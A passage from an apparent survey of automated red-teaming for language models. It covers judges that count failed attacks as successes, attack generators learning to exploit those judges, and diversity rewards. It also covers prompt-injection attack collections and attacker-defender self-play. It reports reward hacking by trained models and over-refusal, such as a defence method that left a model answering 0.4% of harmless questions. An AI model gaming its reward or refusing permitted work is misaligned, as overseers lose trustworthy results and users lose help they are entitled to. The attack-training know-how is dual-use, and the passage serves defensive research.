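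Other judges tend to make the opposite error, counting failed attacks as successes. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 matched the human consensus on 92 of 97 replies, and all five errors were false successes. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) audited two judges of attacks on AI agents by inspecting records of what the agents had done. One judge agreed with the audit in 94% of cases and the other in 98%, and again every error was a false success. The audit sampled equal numbers of reported successes and failures, so about 12% of the first judge's reported successes were false, and about 4% of the second's.

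AI judges can also agree with humans much less often on difficult cases. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labelled 618 replies, most of them chosen because the automated grader had given inconsistent verdicts or none. When the grader's five judgements of a reply were split, it agreed with the annotator no more often than chance. Overall, the annotator confirmed 85% of the successes in the automated labels, but those labels included only 69% of the successes the annotator found. The automated count was therefore too low, so a judge's errors can also understate the danger.

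### When most reported successes are false

A judge can do well in these checks and still be misleading when real successes are rare. Suppose that 0.5% of attacks work, and that the judge recognizes 90% of these but also counts 2% of failed attacks as successes. Out of 10,000 attacks, it counts 45 of the 50 that work and 199 of the 9,950 that fail as successes. Its verdict is correct for 98% of the attacks, but it reports a success rate of 2.4%, and about four in five of the 244 successes it reports are false.

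In general, if s is the true success rate, c the share of successes that the judge catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then

reported success rate = s × c + (1 − s) × f

With c at 90% and f at 2%, the results depend heavily on s:

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 82% |
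| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 8% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 2% |

These error rates are realistic. At the error rates of Timm and colleagues, about 86% of reported successes would be false if the true success rate were 0.5%. This problem affects their own tests much less, because they look for prompts that work on at least 75% of the goals in a subject area, and scattered false passes would hardly ever reach that threshold.

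*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar share of false successes in practice. The researchers ran several attacks on four open models and used one AI judge to flag harmful replies. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies and found only 1,437 of them, about 22%, to be harmful, even though they counted partial compliance as harmful whether or not the instructions would have worked. Four other judges did little better than guessing at which of these replies were harmful. That test was unusually hard, because the first judge had already flagged every reply as harmful. Nobody labelled the replies that the first judge had passed as safe, so the number of real successes it missed is unknown.

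One attack tried each request up to 10,000 times and kept the reply most likely to count as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes. Although this attack involves no learning, picking the highest-scoring reply from enough attempts will find the judge's mistakes.

### How training finds the judge's mistakes

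Judges tend to give false passes to particular kinds of reply, and an attacker can learn to elicit those replies. Random false passes would do limited damage to training, because every failed attack would have the same small chance of a reward and attacks that work would still score highest on average.

If GRPO uses eight attacks per group, with the error rates from the example above and 0.5% of attacks working, about 15% of groups contain a false success, while only 3.5% contain a real success that the judge catches. When all eight attacks in a group fail but the judge wrongly passes one, that attack gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. With a correct judge, all eight would have had an advantage of 0. The judge's mistake therefore trains the generator to produce more attacks like the failed one it passed.

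In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used AI judges of maths answers to study which of a judge's mistakes a model exploits first. They multiply how often the model produces a certain kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepts it, and call the result its exposure. A kind of answer that makes up 1% of the model's output and passes half the time has an exposure of 0.5%. One that always passes but appears once in a thousand answers has an exposure of 0.1%, so the model should start exploiting it later.

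The researchers' small model rarely wrote worthless answers by itself, so they first fine-tuned it to produce 14 kinds, such as a lone bracket, at different rates. The model then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the kind of answer with the highest exposure became common first, while the kind that the judge accepted most often did so in only six. Acceptance mattered more later, because once one kind made up most of a group, only a kind that the judge accepted even more often could overtake it.

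Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the starting model solved about 17% of the time. On these, a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, and its advantage is about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Attacks on a well-defended model succeed far less than 17% of the time, so attack training may be especially prone to exploitation. However, the experiment didn't include attack generators, and Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 training steps when they left out the preparatory fine-tuning.

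A more accurate judge helps, but not reliably. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 pairings of a judge and a model in training, and found that models fooled the more accurate judges less deeply (a correlation of −0.69, with a wide margin of error). But in the maths experiments, models exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, and one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge's performance on ordinary answers did not reveal that it would accept a lone bracket as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other judge.

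*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes reward hacking in attack training that used a numerical score instead of a judge's verdict. The score depended on how likely the target was to output a certain phrase, and the attacker could choose both the phrase and the prompt around it. The attacker quickly learned to repeat the phrase many times, because that made the target more likely to echo it.

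The direction of a judge's mistakes also matters. An attacker benefits when the judge calls a harmless reply harmful, while a chatbot in safety training benefits when the judge lets a harmful reply through. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied the chatbot's side with Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability instead of written text. On one set of human-labelled replies, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones as safe but never confidently flagged a harmless one. A chatbot could exploit mistakes like these, but an attacker would mostly lose rewards it should have earned.

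In these experiments, when the chatbot's reward was Jev's probability that a reply was safe, the amount of harmful text that Jev confidently missed fell in all 11 training runs, and the drop was clear in seven. When the researchers rounded the probability to a yes or no, that amount rose in both runs.

Other judges missed many of the same cases. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 cases that Jev confidently missed, where Lee and colleagues would have expected about three if the two judges' mistakes were independent. This overlap limits the common safeguard of training an attacker on one judge's scores and testing it with another. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) combines a separate test judge with human evaluation, which is safer because people can catch mistakes that both judges share.

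### Checking the reward

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, looked for false successes in attack training at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Their attacker tests guardrails, the filters that screen messages to and from a chatbot. In each round it writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. A judge scores the chatbot's reply from 0 to 1 for how well it complies with a policy, and the attacker's reward is one minus that score. An attack counts as successful if the judge's score is below 0.25.

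When the researchers checked early results by hand, they found fewer real breaches than the rewards indicated. Faults in the testing system can cause this, such as a filter that stops working and lets everything through. The system now gives no reward for empty replies or unreadable verdicts, and excludes both from training.

For some goals, the attacker has to get a particular piece of personal information, such as a phone number, past a detector. It can appear to succeed by omitting the number or changing a digit, because the detector then has nothing to find. A check on the attack itself therefore has to reject these tricks but accept the correct number in disguise. Liu and colleagues tested several checkers on 800 examples written by the attacker. When the information was missing, an earlier model-based checker wrongly reported it as present 13.5% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Anthropic's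 Opus 4.8 and 2.5% for Jev.

The other check is whether the reply broke the policy that the attack was aimed at. A reply that leaks a customer's email address is a failure, but it doesn't count as a success for an attack with a different goal. Opus 4.8 had judged a large set of stored conversations, and among the attacks it reported as successful, the researchers found 274 where its written explanation described an unrelated failure. One researcher reviewed all 274 and confirmed that every attack had missed its goal.

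Jev rejected 223 of these 274 false wins, or 81.4%. A judge that rejected everything would score 100% on this test, so Jev's rejection rate on other attacks also matters. On a broader sample, it rejected only about a third of the attacks that Opus had reported as successes, but nobody established how many of those rejections were correct. The researchers also trained a small open model, Laya, on Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%. Laya could be a cheap replacement for Opus, but it may have learned Opus's mistakes too, and the researchers did not report how it handled the 274 false wins.

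The study shows that a strong judge can reward attacks that missed their goal. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected suspicious cases instead of taking a random sample. They also made all their comparisons on stored examples and did not retrain an attacker with the stricter judge. An attacker retrained this way might find more real breaches or receive too few rewards to learn from.

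## Keeping the attacks varied

Training can produce a poor attack generator even if the judge makes no mistakes. If one attack works reliably, repeating it earns as much reward as finding a new one, so training tends towards mode collapse, as it did with Gopher's "invisible" questions. Repeating one attack reveals only one weakness, so researchers have looked for ways to train generators whose prompts are varied and still work.

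### Why maximising reward narrows the attacks

The training objective is part of the cause. With a KL penalty, the best possible attacker weights each prompt's starting probability by e^(R/β), where R is the prompt's average score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to write two prompts with average scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the best attacker writes the better one 2.7 times as often when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.01. In the second case, the other prompt almost disappears even though it works nearly as well. A heavier penalty keeps both, but Hong and colleagues found that it makes the attacks much less effective.

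Training can also lose an attack that works as well as the one it keeps. Suppose two attacks always succeed, but the attacker initially writes one in 10% of attempts and the other in 0.1%. With eight attempts per group, the common attack appears in 57% of groups and the rare one in fewer than 1%, so GRPO reinforces the common one far more often. Once the common attack fills whole groups, every attempt succeeds and every advantage is 0, so the attacker has no incentive to look for the other attack.

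A rising success rate can hide this narrowing. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker with GRPO, rewarded it only for success, and measured how much its attacks on the same goal differed. After 24 updates, that difference had fallen to 61–63% of the untrained attacker's level in all three runs, while the success rate was still improving.

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker by plain reinforcement learning against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and it ended up writing almost the same prompt every time. Its prompts worked in 98.45% of attempts on that model. When tried on ten other models, they worked 90.81% of the time on one and never on the other nine, so testing those nine with this attacker would have revealed no weaknesses.

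### Rewarding novelty

The most direct remedy is to reward the attacker for writing new prompts. Hong and colleagues' version, curiosity-driven red-teaming, keeps the judge's score and the KL penalty, and adds a reward for randomness and two novelty bonuses. One bonus falls as the new prompt shares more short word sequences with earlier prompts. The other uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and falls as the new prompt's embedding gets closer to earlier ones. Each new prompt joins the earlier ones, so repeating it should bring a smaller reward each time.

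In Hong and colleagues' tests on two older models, GPT-2 and Dolly-7B, the bonuses made the attacks more varied without reducing the share that drew toxic replies. Results against models with safety training are mixed. Hong and colleagues also reported toxic replies from a Llama 2 model, but when Lee and colleagues ran the method against Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat, the prompts were varied but none worked. The method adds up several rewards with fixed weights, and when successes are rare, the attacker may be able to reliably earn only the novelty reward.

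Padmakumar and colleagues had similar trouble when they added a diversity term to their general-purpose attacker. In one setup, the term slightly reduced success on the training goals but improved success on unseen goals and made the successful attacks more varied. When they added it to their best setup, training collapsed, and they couldn't explain why.

The embedding bonus also has a flaw, which *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces to its use of the average similarity to all earlier prompts. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 prompts and then finds one with a similarity of 0 to all of them. After it has repeated that prompt 100 times, the next copy has an average similarity of only about 0.01, so the bonus has barely fallen. *DiveR-CT* instead compares each new prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours. After 16 copies, all 16 neighbours are identical to the new prompt,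 and the bonus is at its lowest.

### A threshold instead of a maximum

DiveR-CT also changes what counts as enough success. For a red-teamer, a reply that the judge scores at 0.96 is hardly more useful than one at 0.83, and the judge may be wrong about which is worse. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the attacker to keep its average harm score above a threshold and otherwise to write prompts that are as varied as possible:

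maximise variety, subject to average harm score ≥ d

During training, the weight on the harm score rises while the average score is below the threshold d. It falls once the average is above d, leaving more of the reward for variety. Readable prose is treated the same way, as a minimum standard.

Attacks are easy to vary if they don't have to work, so Zhao and colleagues compared methods at similar success rates. DiveR-CT scored 0.75 for variety of wording and the curiosity method scored 0.57, both with about 87% of attacks succeeding. Plain reinforcement learning succeeded 88.5% of the time but scored only 0.04. DiveR-CT's lead over the curiosity method was much smaller in average embedding distance, at 0.38 against 0.36.

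The threshold also makes the success rate easier to control. Setting it to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gave success rates of 49%, 69% and 87%, whereas the curiosity method needed trial and error to find weights that gave comparable rates. Optimizing less heavily for the judge's score also seems to reduce reward hacking. When a classifier not used in training rescored the attacks, DiveR-CT retained more of its success rate than the other methods did. These results come from attacks on a small GPT-2 model, but DiveR-CT also produced more varied attacks than the other methods against two Llama chat models.

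### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues make variety part of the goal itself. Their attacker should write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so a prompt with half the reward of another should appear half as often instead of vanishing. They use a method called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which trains on this loss:

loss = [log Z + log(attacker's probability of x) − log R(x)]²

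Here R(x), the reward for prompt x, combines the harm of the replies with how likely the starting model is to produce the prompt. Z is a constant that the system learns during training. If the loss is 0 for every prompt, the generator produces each prompt with probability exactly R(x)/Z.

This target has the same general form as the solution to the objective with a KL penalty, so a low enough β still makes the target narrow. Its practical advantage is that the loss works on any prompt, including old ones. The system stores past prompts and keeps learning from them, so a rare success isn't lost after one update.

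Choosing β was difficult because some settings gave effective but repetitive attacks, while others gave varied attacks that rarely worked. Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They collected every prompt from the first stage that was harmful and natural enough, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them all with equal weight. This raised the success rate against Gemma-2b-it from 11.57% to 85.16%. The same attacker succeeded in 23% to 77% of attempts on the ten other models, where the collapsed attacker had mostly scored 0%.

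Unlike the other methods, this one needs initial training. Lee and colleagues first trained the attacker on 3,003 harmful prompts from existing datasets. Zhao and colleagues object that this leaves the attacker dependent on kinds of attack that people have already collected.

### Retraining the target

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that even GFlowNet attackers concentrated on a few easy kinds of harm. One kept rewording the same question about how to find out where somebody lives. The researchers address this by making old attacks stop working.

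1. The attacker trains against the target as usual, and the system saves every successful prompt.
2. After a set number of steps, the researchers fine-tune the target to refuse the saved prompts.
3. They reset the attacker to its starting weights and clear its memory of past rewards.
4. The new attacker trains against the hardened target, where the easy attacks no longer pay.
5. After several rounds, a final attacker learns to imitate the successful prompts from all of them.

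Variety increased from round to round and levelled off after the fifth. The extra fine-tuning added 1 hour 18 minutes, or around 6%, to about 22.5 hours of attacker training.

To compare this with an ordinary GFlowNet, the researchers hardened a copy of the target with each method's prompts, then attacked each copy with the other method. Active Attacks succeeded in 31.28% of attempts on the copy hardened with GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet succeeded in 0.07% on the copy hardened with Active Attacks prompts. The abstract of *Active Attacks* presents this as a gain of more than 400 times, but that figure is a ratio of different attackers' success rates on different targets. The 31.28% is more informative because it measures how vulnerable the target remained after hardening with GFlowNet prompts. The attackers and targets were small, with at most 7 billion parameters in the main tests. The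 method also requires a target that the red-teamer can retrain.

Updating the target may not be enough without the reset. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) studied attackers trained alongside a defender. Updating the defender delayed the narrowing, but by iteration 24 the attackers were about as narrow as those trained without defender updates.

### OpenAI's method

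These remedies change how an attacker explores. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) also changed its goals in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that a language model is good at listing varied goals but bad at achieving them, while reinforcement learning has the opposite strengths. So they used a model to write the goals and reinforcement learning to find attacks that achieve them. The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attacker was a model about the size of GPT-3.5 with no safety training, since a safety-trained attacker might refuse.

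**Goals and graders.** For prompt injection, GPT-4 Turbo wrote pairs of instructions and criteria. In one harmless example, the instruction is to persuade the user to exercise daily, and the criterion is that the reply urges daily exercise. For jailbreaks, a model converted prompts from Anthropic's human red-teaming data into the same format, giving 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing. A language model then graded each reply by answering a yes/no question based on the criterion, and the probability it assigned to "yes" was the score. In the jailbreak tests, the success reward was the average of this score and one from OpenAI's general moderation classifier.

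**Staying near an example.** For each goal, the attacker's instructions include a simple example attack. These examples rarely work, but they differ from goal to goal. The attacker's first attempt gets a higher reward if its embedding is close to the example's, which discourages the attacker from using one prompt for every goal.

The attacker makes five attempts in sequence at each goal in training and ten in testing. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they succeeded, and from the second attempt onwards it gets a higher reward the more its new attempt differs from them. The difference is measured only against the most similar earlier attempt, so the attacker can't make up for nearly copying one attempt by being unlike the others.

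**Differing in style.** An ordinary embedding mixes what an attack asks for with how it asks. To isolate the second, Beutel and colleagues take the embeddings of the example attacks for all the goals in a batch and find the directions in which they lie. They then subtract the part of each attack's embedding that lies along those directions:

style(attack) = embedding(attack) − its projection onto the goal directions

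The diversity reward is 1 minus the highest similarity between the new attack's style and that of any earlier attempt, adjusted for the number of attempts.

**Multiplying the terms.** Padding an attack with arbitrary text is an easy way to look different, so there is also a penalty for length. The full reward is

reward = success × closeness to example × difference in style × length score

The closeness term applies only to the first attempt, and the style term only to later ones. The terms are multiplied, so a low score on any one of them lowers the whole reward. If they were added, an attack scoring 1 for success and 0 for difference would tie with one scoring 0.5 on both. With multiplication, the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.25.

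The jailbreak results below are averages over the ten attempts. Diversity is based on embedding similarity, and higher numbers mean more variety. The moderation classifier alone judged success in the second column, and the graders for the individual goals judged it in the last column.

| Method | Success | Diversity | Style diversity | Success on the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting, no training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 | not reported |
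| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Curiosity bonus | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Generated goals, trained on single attempts | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Full method, with style reward | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The full method succeeded somewhat less often than plain reinforcement learning but produced much more varied attacks. Its comparison with the curiosity bonus is less certain, because the success rate of the curiosity method differed enormously between training runs.

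The last column shows a more serious problem. Plain reinforcement learning scored 0 on the intended goals because its reward came from the moderation classifier and didn't include them. The full method did include them in its reward, but still reached only 0.03. Beutel and colleagues found that the attacker mostly optimized for the moderation score rather than the goal. The way they combined the two scores probably contributed. They multiplied the main reward terms so that a high score on one couldn't make up for neglecting another, but they averaged the two success scores, so an attack that missed its goal could still receive half the success reward.

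In the prompt injection tests, the goal's own grader supplied the whole success reward, and this problem disappeared. The full method succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 2% for one-shot prompting. Training on single attempts did almost as well, at 32%, but that attacker wrote nearly the same attack each time it retried a goal. Attackers trained on several attempts wrote more varied attacks as they continued.

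### Measuring variety

How varied a set of attacks looks depends on the measure. Word overlap is the simplest measure and the easiest to game. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attack generator for prompt injection, when rewarded for varied text, kept using the same trick but changed capital letters and wording, or put irrelevant text in front.

Embedding distance measures differences in meaning rather than wording, but much of an attack's meaning comes from its subject. The same trick applied to car theft and to money laundering gives two prompts that are far apart, which is why *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes the measure as confounded by intent. In the OpenAI study, the curiosity method's attacks scored as varied on the metrics, but people who read them found them fairly uniform.

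Embedding distance can even miss repetition of the subject. Yun and colleagues found high distances among prompts that fell into only a few categories of harm. They switched to what they call categorical distance, which amounts to the share of prompt pairs that fall into different Llama Guard harm categories. Because this measures only the variety of harms, a single trick that worked for every category would score very well.

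Counting distinct tactics comes closest to what a red-teamer wants to know, but someone has to decide what counts as a tactic. *CoFiBreak* uses a language model to sort attacks into a fixed list of tactics. An attacker rewarded for covering more of the list found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful tactics as the best rival method. But a fixed list can't be used to count tactics that aren't on it, and red-teamers most want to find new ones.

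Differences between experiments make published scores even harder to compare. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that runs five methods, including the curiosity bonus and DiveR-CT, on the same learning algorithm. It also identifies three faults in earlier evaluations. They used novelty scores recorded during training, which compare early prompts with a short history and late prompts with a long one. They also let gibberish count as variety and had no single score that combined variety with success.

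*RedRFT* calculates variety after training has finished, using the whole record of prompts:

diversity of a prompt = −ln(density of prompts around it)

If one prompt's region is ten times as crowded as another's, its diversity score is about 2.3 points lower. The combined score leaves out gibberish and prompts whose replies were not harmful enough. It multiplies each remaining prompt's diversity score by the harm of the reply and adds up the results.

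On this benchmark, DiveR-CT did better than the curiosity bonus, which supports using a threshold. Zheng and colleagues also found the KL penalty essential, whereas *PISmith* dropped it. The tasks were very different, since *RedRFT*'s attackers could write only ten tokens (words or parts of words) and were trying to draw out toxic text. *RedRFT*'s diversity score measures how crowded a region is, so it doesn't distinguish a new tactic from a new subject.

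### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers often retrain the target on successful attacks, so a repetitive collection could leave it poorly protected. In November 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported on a study, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks ended up easier to hijack.

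The researchers ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, and saved every attack that worked at any point in training. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to retrain a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each set of attacks, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection.

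They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks that neither had been trained on. One used fixed text, and the other two rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts per task. The most successful attack against each copy worked on 19 tasks (47.5%) for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 11 tasks (27.5%) for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

PISmith's collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other settings, which used a different model, a different training method or both. But the gaps there were only one or two tasks out of 40, and on the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, the two collections were almost the same size. The evidence that more attacks can give a weaker defence therefore comes mostly from one pair of agents. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the researchers chose ones where simple attacks had already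 succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B. Both agents had been retrained, so the result doesn't show that training on attacks is worse than not training at all.

He and colleagues suspected that both collections contained many versions of a few tactics, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, without mentioning its particular task. They turned the descriptions into embeddings and reduced them to 32 basic tactics that could be combined to reproduce the rest. Another model then rated how well these tactics explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

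If an attack generator keeps finding new tactics, this rating should rise as its collection grows. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first 50 of 250 training steps. Thousands of later successful attacks added almost nothing to the rating.

He and colleagues then used the measure as a reward for their own attack generator:

coverage reward = success × (1 − how well known tactics explain the attack)

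Success is scored as 1 or 0, so a strange attack that fails earns no reward. The system updates its list of tactics every 25 steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an earlier tactic. The rating reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B.

This generator succeeded on 70.54% of the training tasks and collected 8,299 attacks, both more than PISmith. But when the researchers retrained Qwen3-4B on these attacks in the same way as before, the strongest test attack succeeded on only 20% of the 40 tasks. The generator's collections gave the lowest attack success rate in all four settings, so a large collection can produce a good defence if its attacks are varied enough. He and colleagues don't claim that variety is the whole explanation, because the collections also differed in size and in how the generators sampled attacks, and nobody compared the model's ratings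 of tactics with human judgement.

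## Training the attacker and the defender together

Adversarial training means retraining a target on attacks written to break it, as He and colleagues did with the collections from PISmith and RL-Hammer. Saved attacks exploit weaknesses the target had before retraining, so they give little idea of what a new attacker could do to the retrained version. Developers can repeat the cycle or train the attacker and the target against each other, in which case researchers call the target the defender.

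### From rounds to self-play

The early systems worked in rounds. In MART (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the attacker wrote prompts, the target answered them, and scoring models sorted the results. The researchers then fine-tuned the attacker on the prompts that had worked and the target on its own good replies, and started again. SEAS (2024) also updated both models in rounds. When rounds are long, each model trains against a fixed opponent for too long, so the attacker can spend a whole round refining an attack that the target's next update will block.

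Self-play updates the attacker and the defender continuously. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both roles. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a benign one to look suspicious, without changing what it asks for. As the defender, it sees only the rewritten request and replies. In either role, it can reason privately first. A classifier called WildGuard then labels whether the request and the reply were each harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

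The defender earns h points for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also earns f points for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and loses f for answering a harmful request or refusing a benign one. The attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed, which makes the game zero-sum.

| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f | −h − f |
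| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f | h + f |
| Benign | Harmless answer | h + f | −h − f |
| Benign | Refusal | h − f | f − h |

The attacker gains when the defender produces harmful text or refuses a harmless request. If half the requests are harmless, a defender that refuses everything averages a reward of h per request, while one that handles every request correctly averages h + f.

### What the equilibrium result promises

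A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of their game, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The proof uses simpler scoring, in which an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores at least 0, and a refusal scores exactly 0. The attacker tries to minimize the average score, and the defender tries to maximize it.

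At equilibrium, the defender never gives an unsafe reply. If it gave one to some prompt, an attacker that always sent that prompt would bring the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average would already be −1. But the defender could then raise it to 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. With random replies, the same argument shows only that the *average* score for each prompt is at least 0. A defender that replied unsafely 10% of the time and scored 0.2 on its other replies would average 0.08, so the theorem would not rule it out.

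The theorem also allows an equilibrium with a useless defender, in which the attacker sends only prompts that are best refused and the defender refuses everything. The defender can't raise its score, and the attacker can't lower it because every prompt scores 0. Self-RedTeam needs its benign requests and its refusal points to discourage this outcome.

Practice departs from the theorem's other assumptions as well:

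- "Safe" means only that the judge scores the reply as safe.
- The theorem's attacker can send any prompt, whereas the real one rewrites requests from a set of 26,000, in a single message.
- Both roles earn extra points for using the right format, and the attacker earns more for keeping the request's meaning, so the total rewards don't add up to zero. Liu and colleagues treat these points as a soft version of fixed rules, but the two match exactly only if the penalties are infinitely large.
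- Nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium. The researchers stopped after 200 steps.

The theorem gives a reason to train both sides, but only experiments can show how much it helps.

### What Self-RedTeam achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies 86.4% of the time before training and 48.9% afterwards. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps refining its prompt, the success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. The training game had no attacks spread over several messages, and against X-Teaming, which works that way, the rate fell only from 88% to 80%.

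To measure the effect of updating the attacker during training, the researchers also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. On WildJailbreak, the self-play version of Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful replies 37.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the version trained on fixed attacks. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that mostly ask the model to play a character without rules, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.6% for self-play and 10.4% for fixed attacks.

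Self-play also kept the attacker's tactics more varied. When the researchers trained an attacker against a frozen defender, it used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

Liu and colleagues checked for over-refusal with XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Qwen2.5-7B answered 94.8% of these before self-play and 96.0% afterwards. LLM-LAT, another defensive training method they tested for comparison, made Llama-3.1-8B almost perfectly harmless but cut the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

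The good balance between safety and helpfulness depended on how the models were trained. When Llama-3.1-8B trained without private reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of benign requests that looked suspicious, versus 93.6% when it could reason first. Self-play alone also lowered Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding ordinary conversations to the training raised the win rate to 38.1% but reduced the safety gain.

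### Giving the attacker a head start

Microsoft's June 2026 study *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained separate attacker and defender models with GRPO, updating each for ten steps while the other stayed frozen. The defender's reward for a harmful goal was one minus the attack's score. For a benign request, it was a helpfulness score, so a defender that refused everything would lose points.

The researchers trained the attacker alone before letting the defender learn. Blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so when both models started from scratch, the defender soon dominated and had little left to learn from. Averaged over three runs each, defenders gave harmful replies to 21.8% of WildJailbreak requests when the attacker had a head start and 32.1% when it didn't. The results without the head start varied so much between runs that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

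The table shows the main results for a Qwen2.5-7B defender, alongside AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues' DPO-based system. The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks that drew a harmful reply. The last two give the share of benign requests the defender answered.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Benign, XSTest | Benign, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
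| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| GRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

Training against the larger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender refused more than a tenth of WildJailbreak's benign requests. AdvGame gave the best protection, but its defender refused nearly a fifth of the harmless XSTest questions. A safety score reported without a refusal score would not show these refusals.

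The GRPO defenders improved least on DAN. The researchers think this may be because their attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, which left the defender with little practice against anything else. Rewarding the attacker for more random wording did not fix this. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies instead, as PIPETTE later did for prompt injection.

The study also reports that its defenders answered more XSTest questions than Self-RedTeam's. Its figure for Self-RedTeam, 82.8%, comes from Paulus and colleagues. The latest version of Liu and colleagues' paper reports 96.0% for the same base model, so the advantage may have disappeared.

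### Repairing the reward model too

Joint training can entrench a judge's mistakes. If the judge labels a harmful reply safe, a zero-sum game rewards the defender for writing it and penalises the attacker for finding the prompt that produced it. Training then teaches the attacker to avoid such prompts and doesn't correct the defender's replies to them.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in RLHF, where the reward model (the preference model that scores the target's replies) may itself have learned to approve harmful text. Its attacker is a language model that writes prompts by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. The attacker's weights stay fixed, but the system chooses a component more often after it has contributed to a successful attack.

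For each prompt, the attacker also writes one harmful reply and one safe reply. The target answers the prompt and a separate judge scores its answer for harm, while the reward model scores the two prepared replies. This reveals three kinds of failure:

- **The reward model fails:** it gives the harmful reply a high score, although the target behaved safely.
- **The target fails:** it writes something harmful, which the reward model would have penalised.
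- **Both fail:** the target writes something harmful and the reward model approves of it, so further training would reinforce the behaviour.

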